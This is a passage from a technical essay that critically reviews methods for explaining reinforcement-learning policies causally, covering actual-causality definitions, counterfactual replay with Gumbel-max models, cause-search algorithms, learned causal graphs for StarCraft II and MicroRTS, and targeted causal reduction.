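Equations also leave out what people regard as normal. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. The older versions call it a cause, and the 2015 version calls it part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and combined them with a theory of defaults. The analyst judges how normal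 different situations are, and disregards hypothetical situations that are not at least as normal as what happened. Somebody has to supply these judgements for a trained policy, because neither the network nor the environment contains them.

### Applying it to features, actions and agents

The outcome φ need not be a crash. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, take it to be a single action and look for the features that caused it, using the 2005 version of the definition. Their algorithm tries each set of features in turn. It first checks whether changing the set changes the action. If not, it looks for β other features whose changes leave the action alone but make the set decisive. The responsibility score is

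$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{t(1+\beta)}$$

Here t is the number of ways the algorithm tried to set the other features, and σ is the sum, over those tries, of the share of the set's possible values that changed the action. Suppose the floor type has three possible values, and switching to either of the other two would change the action. No other feature has to change, so the score is 2/3. If one other feature had to change first, the score would be 1/3.

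They illustrated the method with a robot that must reach one of several goals before it breaks down. In one scenario, the robot turned left when it was two steps from failure. The time to failure had the highest score (0.85), followed by the robot's location (0.68) and the fact that it was not on a repair cell (0.60). This makes sense, because the robot would have broken down on the direct route to the nearby goal.

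A second model treats the *calculation* of the policy as the causal system. Its equations are those of value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best policy by applying the Bellman equations repeatedly. Rewards and transition probabilities can then be causes of an action. In a scenario where repairs earned a positive reward, only the reward for the third goal was a cause of the robot's left turn. The other goals did not matter because the robot was heading for a place where it could collect the repair reward again and again. The explanation revealed that the objective was badly specified. However, this model suits a planner better than a trained network, because changing a reward does not affect a network until somebody retrains it.

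In a study by the same researchers, 189 people watched clips of simulated motorway driving and ranked seven explanations of the car's actions. Among explanations that used the same type of information, people preferred those from the causal method to those from an older heuristic. One heuristic explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal one added that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. But people preferred a heuristic explanation based on features to causal explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities. The study measured which explanations people preferred, and these may not identify what determined the action.

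To explain how an episode ended, we can instead let X be a set of actions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic do this for teams of agents in their 2022 paper on decentralised decision processes. They found that well-known definitions can pick out counterintuitive causes for such teams, and they proposed one that accounts more explicitly for how agents' actions depend on each other. In the wet-road example, if one agent controls the speed and another the brakes, whether the choice of speed counts as a cause depends on whether the second agent would have braked promptly at a lower speed.

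After the causes of an outcome are found, responsibility for it still has to be divided among the agents. Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 in which an agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make its action decisive. Each agent's responsibility is ½ on the wet road and 1 on the dry road. Triantafyllou and co-authors argue that a measure should also consider how many of the actual causes an agent takes part in, and whether the agent can manipulate its own share.

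### Replaying an episode with the same luck

AC2 holds the noise at the values it had in the episode. In a random environment, the analyst has to infer these values from the record before changing the action and replaying the episode. The record may fit several accounts of how the noise works, as with walking and jumping onto the gridworld's ledge, and the answer then depends on which account is right.

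Suppose a car on an icy road can brake or swerve to avoid a fallen branch, and braking works half the time. The car braked and hit the branch. To work out whether swerving would have worked, let the noise U be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let braking work when U is below 0.5. Since braking failed, U must have been at least 0.5. If swerving works whenever U is below 0.8, it would have succeeded with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The table gives the other cases.

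| How the two actions share their luck | Swerving works 50% of the time | Swerving works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The same conditions favour both | 0 | 0.6 |
| Each has its own luck | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Conditions that defeat one favour the other | 1 | 1 |

Each column shows the probability that swerving would have worked, given that braking failed. Within a column, each action has the same success rate in all three models, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The average effect of swerving over many episodes is also the same, but whether braking caused this collision depends on the model. In the left-hand column, choosing to brake was certainly a but-for cause if the luck was opposed and certainly not if it was shared.

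Without choosing a model, we can still calculate bounds. If the action taken succeeds with probability p and the alternative with probability q, then after a failure the probability that the alternative would have succeeded satisfies

$$\max\!\left(0, \frac{q-p}{1-p}\right) \le P \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{q}{1-p}\right)$$

If both actions work half the time, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. It is at least 0.6 if swerving works 80 percent of the time and the other action still works half the time.

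### Gumbel-max models and their alternatives

Many researchers avoid the ambiguity by assuming a particular mechanism. The most popular comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Each possible next state i gets its own noise term G_i, drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, and the environment moves to the state with the highest total:

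$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_i \bigl[\log P(i \mid s, a) + G_i\bigr]$$

With Gumbel noise, each state is selected with exactly its assigned probability. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst draws noise values that result in the observed state, substitutes the probabilities for the alternative action, and finds which state results from the same noise. Repeating this many times gives the counterfactual probabilities.

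For the icy road, the Gumbel-max model gives the same answers as shared luck: 0 when swerving works half the time and 0.6 when it works 80 percent of the time. This follows from a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. Under this property, switching to the alternative action can change the outcome only to one whose probability it raises relative to that of the observed outcome. With two outcomes, stability determines the answer. With three or more, other stable mechanisms can give different answers, so the Gumbel-max model adds a further assumption.

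Stability is plausible when the same difficulty, such as ice, can make any of the actions fail. It would be wrong for two antibiotics that each cure half of all patients by killing different halves of the bacterial strains. A patient whom the first drug failed to cure would certainly have recovered with the second, but the Gumbel-max model gives that recovery a probability of zero. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated their method on a simulated sepsis task, using it to pick out episodes for experts to review. Some wrong counterfactuals are acceptable in that use because the experts check the results, but assigning blame requires more confidence in the mechanism.

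Calculating bounds on counterfactual probabilities avoids the need to assume one causal mechanism. The 2025 method of Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti uses explicit formulas to calculate these bounds for each transition in a decision process, then searches for the policy with the best worst-case return. However, the bounds are sometimes too wide to answer a question usefully, as when they are 0 and 1.

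Another problem is that a long episode can lose its influence on its own counterfactual, as *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) showed. In a Gumbel-max model, an observed step carries information only about the noise terms of states it could have led to. If the alternative action leads to entirely different states, the counterfactual probabilities are the same as in a fresh episode. For example, the gridworld agent's slide off the ledge shows that the ledge was slippery at that moment, but gives no information about conditions along the top row. Any claim about how the agent would have fared there is therefore a forecast, even if the analyst presents it as a counterfactual.

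Kazemi and co-authors measure the observed episode's influence by comparing counterfactual probabilities with ordinary ones, and they build models in which the episode continues to influence the counterfactual. A stricter influence requirement keeps the answer more specific to the episode but can exclude the policy with the highest return. In their experiments, policies that met such requirements could still be optimal or nearly so.

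### Searching for causes

Even when the noise is known, finding the causes can take a lot of computation. In an episode of 100 decisions with four possible actions each, there are 300 ways to change one decision, 44,550 to change two and over four million to change three. For each of these, AC2 also allows many choices of W. Deciding whether a given fact is an actual cause is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm grows steeply with the size of the problem in the worst case. Two papers from 2025 make the search more practical.

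*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) models the agent and its environment together as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. It uses Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic version of the definition, in which a cause must make the outcome more likely. In the paper's small Mountain Car example, a car in a valley has to reach a hilltop. The probability of failing by way of a certain slow, accelerating state is 0.345, and the probability of failing without passing through it is 0.15, so that state is a cause of failure.

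The method writes these requirements as logical and arithmetic constraints and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for a solution to them. Because large chains slow the solver down, the method first groups states using yes-or-no tests, such as whether the car's position is at least 0.4. States in a group can have different chances of failure, so the solver works with ranges of probabilities. It accepts a cause only if the lowest probability of failing through it exceeds the highest probability of failing without it.

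In the Mountain Car example, the first grouping gave 0.1 and 0.15 for the most promising group, so the solver found no cause. The chances of failure within that group ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The algorithm then split the group and found the cause, with the original figures of 0.345 and 0.15. Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that any cause found in the grouped model is also a cause in the full one.

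| Largest model tested | States | Time without grouping | Time with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar Lander | 47,915 | 39 s | 10 s |
| F-16, reaching a set speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16, reaching a set altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

The times with grouping are for the faster of two rules for choosing which group to split. The number of states does not reliably predict how long the analysis takes. Without grouping, a Lunar Lander model with 14,200 states took 37 seconds, while the F-16 model of similar size took more than two and a half hours because the F-16 model's chain was deeper and had fewer branches. On some small models, grouping added more time than it saved.

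In one run, a simulated F-16 on autopilot had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet. The cause of failure was a state at 1,293 feet with a speed of 610, from which the aircraft was certain to exceed its G-force limit. It had climbed so fast that the controller made an abrupt correction. From a similar state at 1,241 feet with a speed of 552, the probability of failure was only 19 percent. In Lunar Lander, the cause was a state in which the craft had drifted to the right of the pad at low altitude. A slightly higher state closer to the pad still led to failure 76 percent of the time.

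Each of these causes is a complete snapshot of the system, and the method does not identify which part of the snapshot was essential, because the two conditions it encodes include no counterpart to AC3. A state from which failure is certain shows when the episode was lost, but the decision that led there may have come earlier. The method compares probabilities across branches of the chain, so it requires no information about how actions share their noise. It establishes that reaching a state made failure more likely, which is weaker than establishing that this failure would not have happened otherwise.

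The experiments also have limits. Reinforcement learning produced the Mountain Car and Lunar Lander controllers, but the F-16 controller plans by optimisation, so the most impressive savings do not involve a learned policy. All the environments were originally deterministic, and the researchers added noise and chose the transition probabilities at random. The percentages therefore apply to the test models, not the original tasks.

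Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, use the 2015 definition and try to find all the causes of an outcome, accepting that they may miss some. Their basic algorithm needs a way to test whether a set of changes prevents the outcome and a heuristic that estimates how close the set comes to preventing it. A simulator can provide the test. The algorithm starts by changing one variable at a time and keeps the b most promising changes. At each later step it extends these by changing another variable or freezing one at its actual value. When a combination prevents the outcome, the algorithm records the changed variables as a cause and the frozen ones as W, and stops extending that combination. Raising b makes the search slower but usually more complete.

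For the broken bottle, the algorithm first changes each variable separately, but the bottle still breaks. In the second round, it finds that the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock still misses. The bottle also survives if neither child throws, but the algorithm rejects the pair of throws as a cause because Suzy's throw alone is a smaller one.

An improved version uses the causal graph to start from the outcome's direct causes and work backwards through their causes, which replaces one large search with several small ones. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact form of this algorithm finds every actual cause. They tested it on a model of attackers trying to obtain a computer's master key. Finding the full set of causes took 0.02 seconds with two attackers, 0.15 seconds with five and 1.23 seconds with ten, which required about 60,000 evaluations of the model. These evaluations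 were quick because each involved only a handful of logical formulas. If replaying an episode in a simulator took a second, the same number of evaluations would take almost 17 hours.

The exact algorithm is less reliable when the graph is missing real arrows. On 300 small random models, it always found the correct causes with the correct graph, and adding false arrows only made it slower. Removing up to one real arrow per variable reduced its success rate to 40 percent, and removing up to two reduced it to 14 percent. If an analyst is unsure whether an arrow is real, it is therefore safer to keep it.

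For random models, the algorithm repeats each test and treats the outcome as prevented if its frequency falls below a chosen threshold. A third algorithm repeats mainly the tests whose results are close to the threshold, which reduced the number of evaluations by up to 37 percent in the master-key model. The threshold can matter much more than the number of repetitions. In the small random models where every variable had a 10 percent chance of taking a wrong value, the algorithm recovered the exact set of causes in 70 percent of models with a threshold of 0.30, but only 37 percent with a threshold of 0.15.

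Reyd and colleagues did not test these algorithms on trained reinforcement learning agents. The closest application they mention is a simulated flock of agents that collides with an obstacle, where the heuristic was the distance from the obstacle's centre. A similar heuristic for the car would be its distance from the truck. But the algorithms accept only variables with a limited number of values, so the analyst would first have to divide speeds and distances into steps. Each problem also needs its own heuristic.

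## Explaining actions with a causal graph of the environment

People explain actions by the results they expect as well as by the causes of past outcomes. In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and train armies, someone might build a supply depot because depots allow a larger army, and a larger army can destroy more of the enemy's buildings. To explain a trained policy's actions this way, an analyst needs a causal graph of the environment that links each action to the reward. However, even an accurate graph of the game may reveal little about the policy that plays it.

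### A graph with actions on its arrows

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) proposed the action influence model, a structural causal model in which every arrow is labelled with an action. A variable has a separate equation for each action that influences it. The paper's model of a simplified StarCraft II match has nine variables and four actions.

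| Action | What it changes | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Number of depots | Number of workers |
| Build a barracks | Number of barracks | Number of workers |
| Train a soldier | Number of soldiers | Numbers of depots and barracks |
| Attack | Enemy units and buildings destroyed | Soldiers' number, health and location; enemy's location |

No arrows lead out of the destroyed units and buildings, and the model treats these two variables as the rewards.

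The analyst draws the graph by hand and fits the equations by regression while the agent trains. The agent stores each step as a record of the state, action, reward and next state. A step in which the agent builds a depot updates only the equation for building depots. Madumal and colleagues wanted equations accurate enough for explanations, which require less accuracy than a full simulation of the game, and linear regression was adequate in most of their tasks.

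### From a chain to an answer

To explain why the agent built a depot, the analyst starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards. The chain runs from depots to soldiers to destroyed units and buildings. This chain is short enough to include whole, but the explanation of a longer one keeps only the first variable, the rewards and the variables immediately before the rewards.

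Answering a "why not" question requires a second set of values, for the alternative action. The variables that lead into that action keep their current values, and the equations give simulated values for the variables that follow from it. The explanation consists of the differences between the actual and alternative chains, along with the rewards of the action taken.

In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings. It builds a depot, and someone asks why it did not build a barracks. The causal chain for building a barracks runs from barracks to soldiers to the same two rewards, destroyed units and destroyed buildings. The counterfactual values match the actual ones except that there are three depots instead of one. The explanation is therefore that the agent prefers to build a depot because it needs more depots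 to destroy more units and buildings.

Simulating the effects of a new barracks could not have raised the number of depots to three, because depots are not on the barracks chain. Madumal and colleagues describe the counterfactual values as the best conditions for choosing the alternative action, according to the model. On that reading, a barracks would become the better choice at three depots.

This answer depends very little on the policy. Suppose one policy builds a depot whenever it has fewer than three, and another builds one on every tenth move regardless of the situation. If both build a depot in this state and the analyst uses the same equations, the explanation will be the same for both, although it is roughly right for the first policy and wrong for the second.

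Madumal and colleagues checked their models in 2020 by using them to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, they compared the predicted next value of the variable with its current value, then chose the action with the largest predicted change. With the best of three types of regression, their predictions were correct 95 percent of the time in StarCraft II, 86 percent in pole balancing, 72 percent in the lunar lander task and 57 percent for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the model could not handle accurately. This method assumes that a good agent takes the action with the biggest effect, so its accuracy measures how often the policy followed that rule. The results include no comparison with always guessing the agent's most common action.

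### A study with 120 participants

The same 2020 paper tested whether the explanations helped people understand a StarCraft II agent. Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through a crowdsourcing platform and divided them into four groups of 30. One group received explanations from the action influence model, and another received explanations from a detailed version that broke actions into smaller ones. Of the two baseline groups, one received no explanations and the other received explanations from an older method, which described an action as likely to increase a certain variable.

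Participants first watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. Those given explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action, and the causal groups received an answer in words and the relevant part of the graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. Four of these tasks involved a chain that had appeared earlier with different values, and the other four required participants to combine chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

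| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
| Detailed action influence model | 10.20 |
| Older method | 8.97 |
| No explanation | 8.53 |

Participants who saw explanations from the action influence model scored significantly higher than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.006) or explanations from the older method (p = 0.034). The group with the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so the effect is easier to judge from correct answers alone. Participants with the action influence model answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 56 percent for the older method and 53 percent for no explanation.

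Participants also found the causal explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the older ones. Average trust was higher with causal explanations too, but the difference was not statistically significant on any of the four scales (confidence, predictability, reliability and safety). Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was poor, a good explanation should not have made people trust it more.

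Participants may have made better predictions because they learned about the game rather than the policy. Someone who learned from the graph that soldiers require barracks could predict the moves of any sensible player more accurately. Scores did not correlate with participants' ratings of their own StarCraft II experience, but the study included only one agent. Testing people on two agents that play the same game differently would show whether the explanations helped them tell the agents apart.

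### Learning the graph from the agent's episodes

Madumal and colleagues acknowledged the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's episodes instead. They divide each step into inputs u, which are the current state features and the action, and outputs v, which are the next values of the features and any other outcomes, such as a crash. They assume that the outputs do not influence one another within a step, so every arrow runs from an input to an output. Each possible arrow then needs only one test:

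$$u_i \to v_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

The graph has an arrow from an input to an output if the input still carries information about the output once all the other inputs are known. Six state features and one action give 7 × 6 = 42 input-output pairs to test.

Holding the other inputs fixed is important because the policy creates correlations. In Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task in which the agent earns 1 point for each new soldier (a "marine"), the agent builds more depots as the game goes on, so game time and the number of depots rise together. When Yu and colleagues omitted the tests and relied on a neural network to find the important inputs, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in determining the number of depots. This led to the absurd explanation that there would be 4 depots because the game time was 140. With the tests, game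 time influenced only its own next value.

An appendix to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* proves that the correct arrows are the same whatever policy collected the data, provided the assumption about outputs holds and every real dependence shows up in the data. Two agents that play completely differently should therefore lead to the same graph. A description of the environment should have this property, but it means the graph alone cannot explain how the agents differ.

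The policy affects which arrows the analyst can find. If it always takes the same action in a given state, no test that holds the state fixed can detect the action's effect. For a version of the lunar lander task with continuous engine controls, Yu and colleagues added noise to an already trained policy while collecting 150,000 samples, which helps. They still found no causes of the craft coming to rest, and concluded that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the policy. That does not follow, because the data may have contained too little variation to reveal the causes.

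Yu and colleagues interpret another missing arrow more convincingly. In StarCraft II, more workers bring in more money, but the learned Build-Marine graph had no arrow from workers to money. They concluded that the agent had not tried building enough workers during training. An analyst who knows the game can thus use a missing arrow to learn something about the agent's experience.

### Weighing the arrows for each action

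The learned graph combines the effects of all actions. To find which arrows matter for one action, Yu and colleagues train a network for each output that predicts it from its direct causes. Every state feature i has a learned vector k_i, and the action produces a vector q^j for output j. The weight of feature i is

$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q^j)}{1 + \sum_{m} \exp(k_m \cdot q^j)}$$

where the sum covers all the features that are direct causes of the output. The action itself receives the remaining weight. For example, if two features have dot products of 2 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39 and 1. Their weights are 7.39/9.39 = 0.79 and 1/9.39 = 0.11, which leaves 0.11 for the action. With a threshold of 0.2, only the arrow from the first feature stays in the graph for that action.

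This mechanism, called attention, also allows continuous actions, which would be impossible with a separate graph for every action. But an attention weight is not a causal effect. The network multiplies each weight by a transformed version of the feature, so a feature with a large weight may still have little influence on the prediction. The weights also depend only on the action, so a given action has the same weights in every state.

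To explain an action, the analyst simulates the next few steps, using the learned model to predict the environment and the policy to choose later actions. Joining the graphs for successive steps gives a chain. In one Build-Marine example, the agent builds depots, raising their number from 7 to 11. Over the next two steps it builds barracks, raising their number from 1 to 6, and then it trains six soldiers for a reward of 6. The short explanation is that the agent built depots because this would eventually lead to six new soldiers. Unlike the chain in an action influence model, this one depends on what the policy will do next, so it would not reach the reward if the policy never built barracks or trained soldiers.

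In 2023, Yu and colleagues tested their method on a small artificial environment with five state features and four actions, designed to contain misleading correlations. The method recovered the true dependencies with 99.3 percent accuracy. Learning a separate graph for each action lowered accuracy to 97.0 percent because it divided the data into four smaller sets. Using attention without the independence tests lowered it to 90.0 percent.

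These percentages look less impressive given how few of the possible arrows are real. Each of the five features could influence each of the five next values under each of the four actions, which makes 100 possible dependencies. Only 26 of them are real according to the environment's equations. If the accuracy score counts all 100, a graph with no arrows would score 74 percent. The tests still removed most of the errors that attention made on its own. Nobody can calculate the same score for StarCraft II, because its true graph is unknown.

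### Estimating an effect for every pair

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) argues that labelling arrows with actions does not work well when many units act at once. Its main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid. Each cell has 27 features, so a state contains 6,912 numbers. Experts replace these with a few quantities that players recognise, such as the number of barracks or long-range ("ranged") units on each side. The trained agent plays blue, and a scripted opponent plays red.

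The method then takes every ordered pair of features and asks whether the first affects the change in the second. It fits Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and gives a range of plausible predictions instead of a single one. Let f be the model's prediction of the change in feature i. The estimated effect of feature j is

$$\tau_{ji} = f(\kappa_j = 1, \text{other features}) - f(\kappa_j = 0, \text{other features})$$

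The counts are standardised, so this compares a count one standard deviation above the average with an average count. The method draws an arrow if the central 95 percent of the estimates are all positive or all negative. For example, it draws an arrow if that central range is 0.1 to 0.6, but not if it is –0.1 to 0.5.

The global graph pools estimates from all recorded states. A local model uses the same trees to estimate the effects in one state, and labels each arrow with the average effect. In one state, blue was building a barracks while red was already producing a "heavy" unit, which takes a long time to kill and does a lot of damage. In the local model, blue barracks increased the number of blue ranged units, which in turn reduced the number of red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit. Zhang and colleagues also simulated building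 a blue heavy unit, and it too destroyed a red one, as the local model had predicted. Both examples are encouraging, but each is only one run.

The choice of a 95 percent interval noticeably affects the global graph. When Zhang and colleagues raised the interval from 90 to 95 percent, five arrows disappeared. Three of these represent game rules: bases produce workers, workers build barracks, and barracks produce heavy units. Raising the interval to 99 percent removed three more arrows, including those in both directions between blue heavy and blue ranged units. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that two features are unrelated.

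### Results on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 episodes of trained agents in each of four tasks. For this test, they included the agent's action in the graph and predicted it from its direct causes. The table also compares the time needed to learn the global graph with the times for PC and FCI, two standard algorithms that use independence tests.

| Task | Features | Accuracy: linear model | Accuracy: decision tree | Accuracy: CausalXRL | Time: PC | Time: FCI | Time: CausalXRL |
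|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

CausalXRL predicted actions best in every task except CartPole, but the test included only cases in which the graph contained a cause for the action. CausalXRL also uses an ensemble of trees, which is more flexible than a linear model or a single tree. Measuring the causal graph's contribution would require comparing CausalXRL with the same kind of ensemble using all the features.

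The speed comparison also needs care because PC and FCI may test a pair of variables repeatedly, holding different groups of other variables fixed each time. Zhang and colleagues give the worst-case complexity of such methods as proportional to n^(k+2), where n is the number of features and k is the largest number of neighbours of any feature in the graph. With 14 features and five neighbours, this gives over 100 million, compared with 14² = 196 for a method that considers each pair once.

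But Yu and colleagues' method also needs only one test per pair, because it uses time order to limit the possible arrows. They give its total running time as proportional to n³N log N, where N is the number of recorded steps. The n² for CausalXRL counts only the models to fit, and each model takes longer to fit as the amount of data grows. CausalXRL was much faster than PC and FCI in tests, but Zhang and colleagues did not time it against Yu's method. The reported 0.5 seconds for MicroRTS-Lite is also surprisingly short, since it leaves less than 3 milliseconds to fit an ensemble of trees for each of the 182 ordered pairs.

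### What eight experts made of the graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested the explanations on eight strategy game players, each with more than seven years of practice. The participants first watched a clip of MicroRTS, wrote down the causal relationships they noticed, and compared them with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, for which they could look at either a local causal model or earlier states and SHAP values, depending on the question.

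Participants answered all eight questions correctly with the local models, and four without them. One example question was which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A participant could answer this by following an arrow in the graph, so a correct answer shows that the graph was readable and agreed with what happened, but it is weaker evidence that the participant understood the policy.

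On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the local models 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and between 4.00 and 4.75 on three questions about trust. Unlike the 120-participant study, this one did not compare trust ratings with those of a group that had no causal explanations. One expert did not at first understand a loop in which heavy and ranged units reduced each other's numbers, and needed help to see that it represented a choice about which units to produce. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and eight participants are too few to measure the size of any benefit.

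### Confounders missing from the record

CausalXRL's estimates represent causal effects only if the recorded features include every confounder. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by stating that their features include all relevant state variables. This is hard to accept for MicroRTS, since counts of units do not record where the units are or how damaged they are.

Suppose red attacks blue's base half the time, and the other counts don't show when. During attacks, the policy keeps three ranged units, and blue loses two workers between records. At other times, the policy keeps one ranged unit, and blue gains one worker. The regression would give an estimated effect of -1.5 on the change in workers for each extra ranged unit, even if ranged units have no effect on workers. Collecting more data would narrow the interval around this estimate without correcting it.

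Zhang and colleagues corrected for one confounder, the game's time step, by adding it to the regressions. Without it, features that tend to change at the same stage of a game could appear to influence each other. They also propose a procedure for experts to agree on features, which accepts a feature if it is observable, clearly defined, plausibly relevant and not redundant. The criteria apply to one feature at a time, so meeting them does not establish that the set includes every confounder.

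Independence tests have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues reduced the hundreds of variables in Build-Marine to six, and any confounder among the discarded variables could create a false arrow. As with the three-feature policy, the analyst can check a doubtful arrow in a simulator, here by adding a ranged unit to a saved state and seeing whether the number of workers changes.

### The policy or the world?

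Madumal and colleagues addressed this question in a follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They conceded that their equations model the environment, and so explain why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. They therefore added a surrogate policy, a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent's choices. The explanation uses only the features that the tree checks on the way to its decision and that also lie on the action's causal chain.

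In one example, the tree's output is to build a depot because there are four soldiers and one barracks. The number of barracks is not on the causal chain from depots to the reward, so the explanation mentions only the soldiers and the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. In a study with 90 participants, this kind of explanation, which also included a prediction of a later action, led to better results than two baselines. The review *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that the method still needs a handmade graph.

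The tree brings the policy into the explanation, but the filter can remove the feature that determined the choice. In the gridworld, the frost-wise policy chooses its route by checking for ice. No action affects the ice, so it is not on any chain that starts from an action, and the filter would delete it. It would be safer to present the features that the policy responds to separately from the effects of its action.

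Yu and colleagues respond by training the policy inside the same causal model that later explains it, which they argue makes explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This does ensure that the policy learned from the effects in the model. But the policy can still rely on a correlated feature, since game time and the number of depots would also rise together in simulated games. The argument also does not apply to their example of the lander with continuous controls, where they fitted the model to an existing policy.

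CausalXRL's graphs reflect both the policy and the environment. Zhang and colleagues describe them as causal surrogates of the policy's behaviour over the recorded episodes, and do not claim to recover the network's internal reasoning. In their conference slides, they say the global graph reveals how the agent's behaviour influences the environment. At the 95 percent setting, this graph contains an arrow from red barracks to blue workers. Red barracks do not produce blue workers, so any such effect must pass through the two players' actions. Changing either the policy or its opponent could therefore remove the arrow, even if the rules of the game stayed the same.

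Researchers still build explanations mainly from models of the environment. Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, learn a structural causal model of a simulated mobile network and its rewards. They use it to explain, among other things, why a certain action leads to a higher reward. This is a reasonable use of the model because the answer depends on the network, not on how the policy chose the action.

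For a sufficiently capable agent, knowledge of the world and knowledge of the policy may be closely connected. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that perform almost as well as possible after every local intervention on their environment. Under certain conditions, such an agent's behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its goals, and the model becomes more accurate as the agent's performance approaches the best possible. Ordinary trained policies may fall far short of this requirement. For example, the gridworld policy that follows the floor's colour fails when someone paints the floor. A correct causal graph of the gridworld would explain the policy's route by the danger of ice, which the policy ignores.

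## Reducing many episodes to one learned cause

A graph with many named variables may still not give a short answer to why a policy does well in some episodes and badly in others. Even a complicated system sometimes has a short answer, though. If random forces push a set of weights joined by springs, predicting each weight's path takes a full simulation, but the horizontal speed of their centre of mass depends only on the sum of the horizontal forces applied over time. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) uses this example to introduce targeted causal reduction. The analyst chooses an outcome to explain, called the target, and the method learns a short summary of the other variables that accounts for how the target responds to interventions.

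The 2023 method learns linear summaries, which are weighted sums. In a preprint of July 2025, Kekić and colleagues extended it to nonlinear summaries and applied it to trained policies. They presented the work at ICLR in April 2026. The conference abstract makes the same claims as the preprint abstract, except that it describes the method as explaining a policy's "global" behaviour.

### Shifting the actions

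For a policy, the target Y is the return or part of it, and the summary Z is a single number computed from the states and actions of an episode. To collect data, the analyst draws a small random shift for each time step from a normal distribution centred on zero. The policy chooses its actions as usual, and the environment receives each action plus its shift. The analyst runs many episodes with the same shifts but fresh noise, recording the states, actions, shifts and rewards, and then draws a new set of shifts. Kekić and colleagues used 100,000 sets of shifts for each policy, with 100 episodes per set. They made the shifts about as large as possible without seriously harming the policy's performance.

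Shifts have an advantage over setting actions to fixed values. If the analyst fixes the torque of a motor at steps 20 and 40, the torque at step 40 no longer responds to anything that happened at step 20, so the second intervention partly hides the effect of the first. With shifts, the policy keeps responding, so the measured effect of a shift includes the policy's own corrections. If the policy undoes a shift at the next step, the shift will barely affect the return, however sensitive the machine is to torque.

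### Interventional consistency

The method learns two maps. The map τ converts an episode into the cause Z, and the map ω converts the list of shifts, i, into a single shift of Z. A small causal model connects them to the target:

$$Z = Z_0 + \omega(i), \qquad Y = \alpha Z + \beta + R$$

Z₀ is the value Z would have without the shifts, and R is noise. The two are independent and normally distributed.

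We now have two ways to work out what a set of shifts does. We can run the shifted episodes and use τ to calculate Z for each one. Or we can skip the simulation, use ω to calculate how far the shifts move Z, and read the result off the small model. The reduction is interventionally consistent if both ways give the same joint distribution of Z and Y for every set of shifts. Exact consistency is rarely possible, so training minimises the average discrepancy:

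$$L_{\text{cons}} = E_i\Bigl[D\bigl(\hat P^{(i)}_\tau(Y, Z)\,\|\,P_H^{(\omega(i))}(Y, Z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

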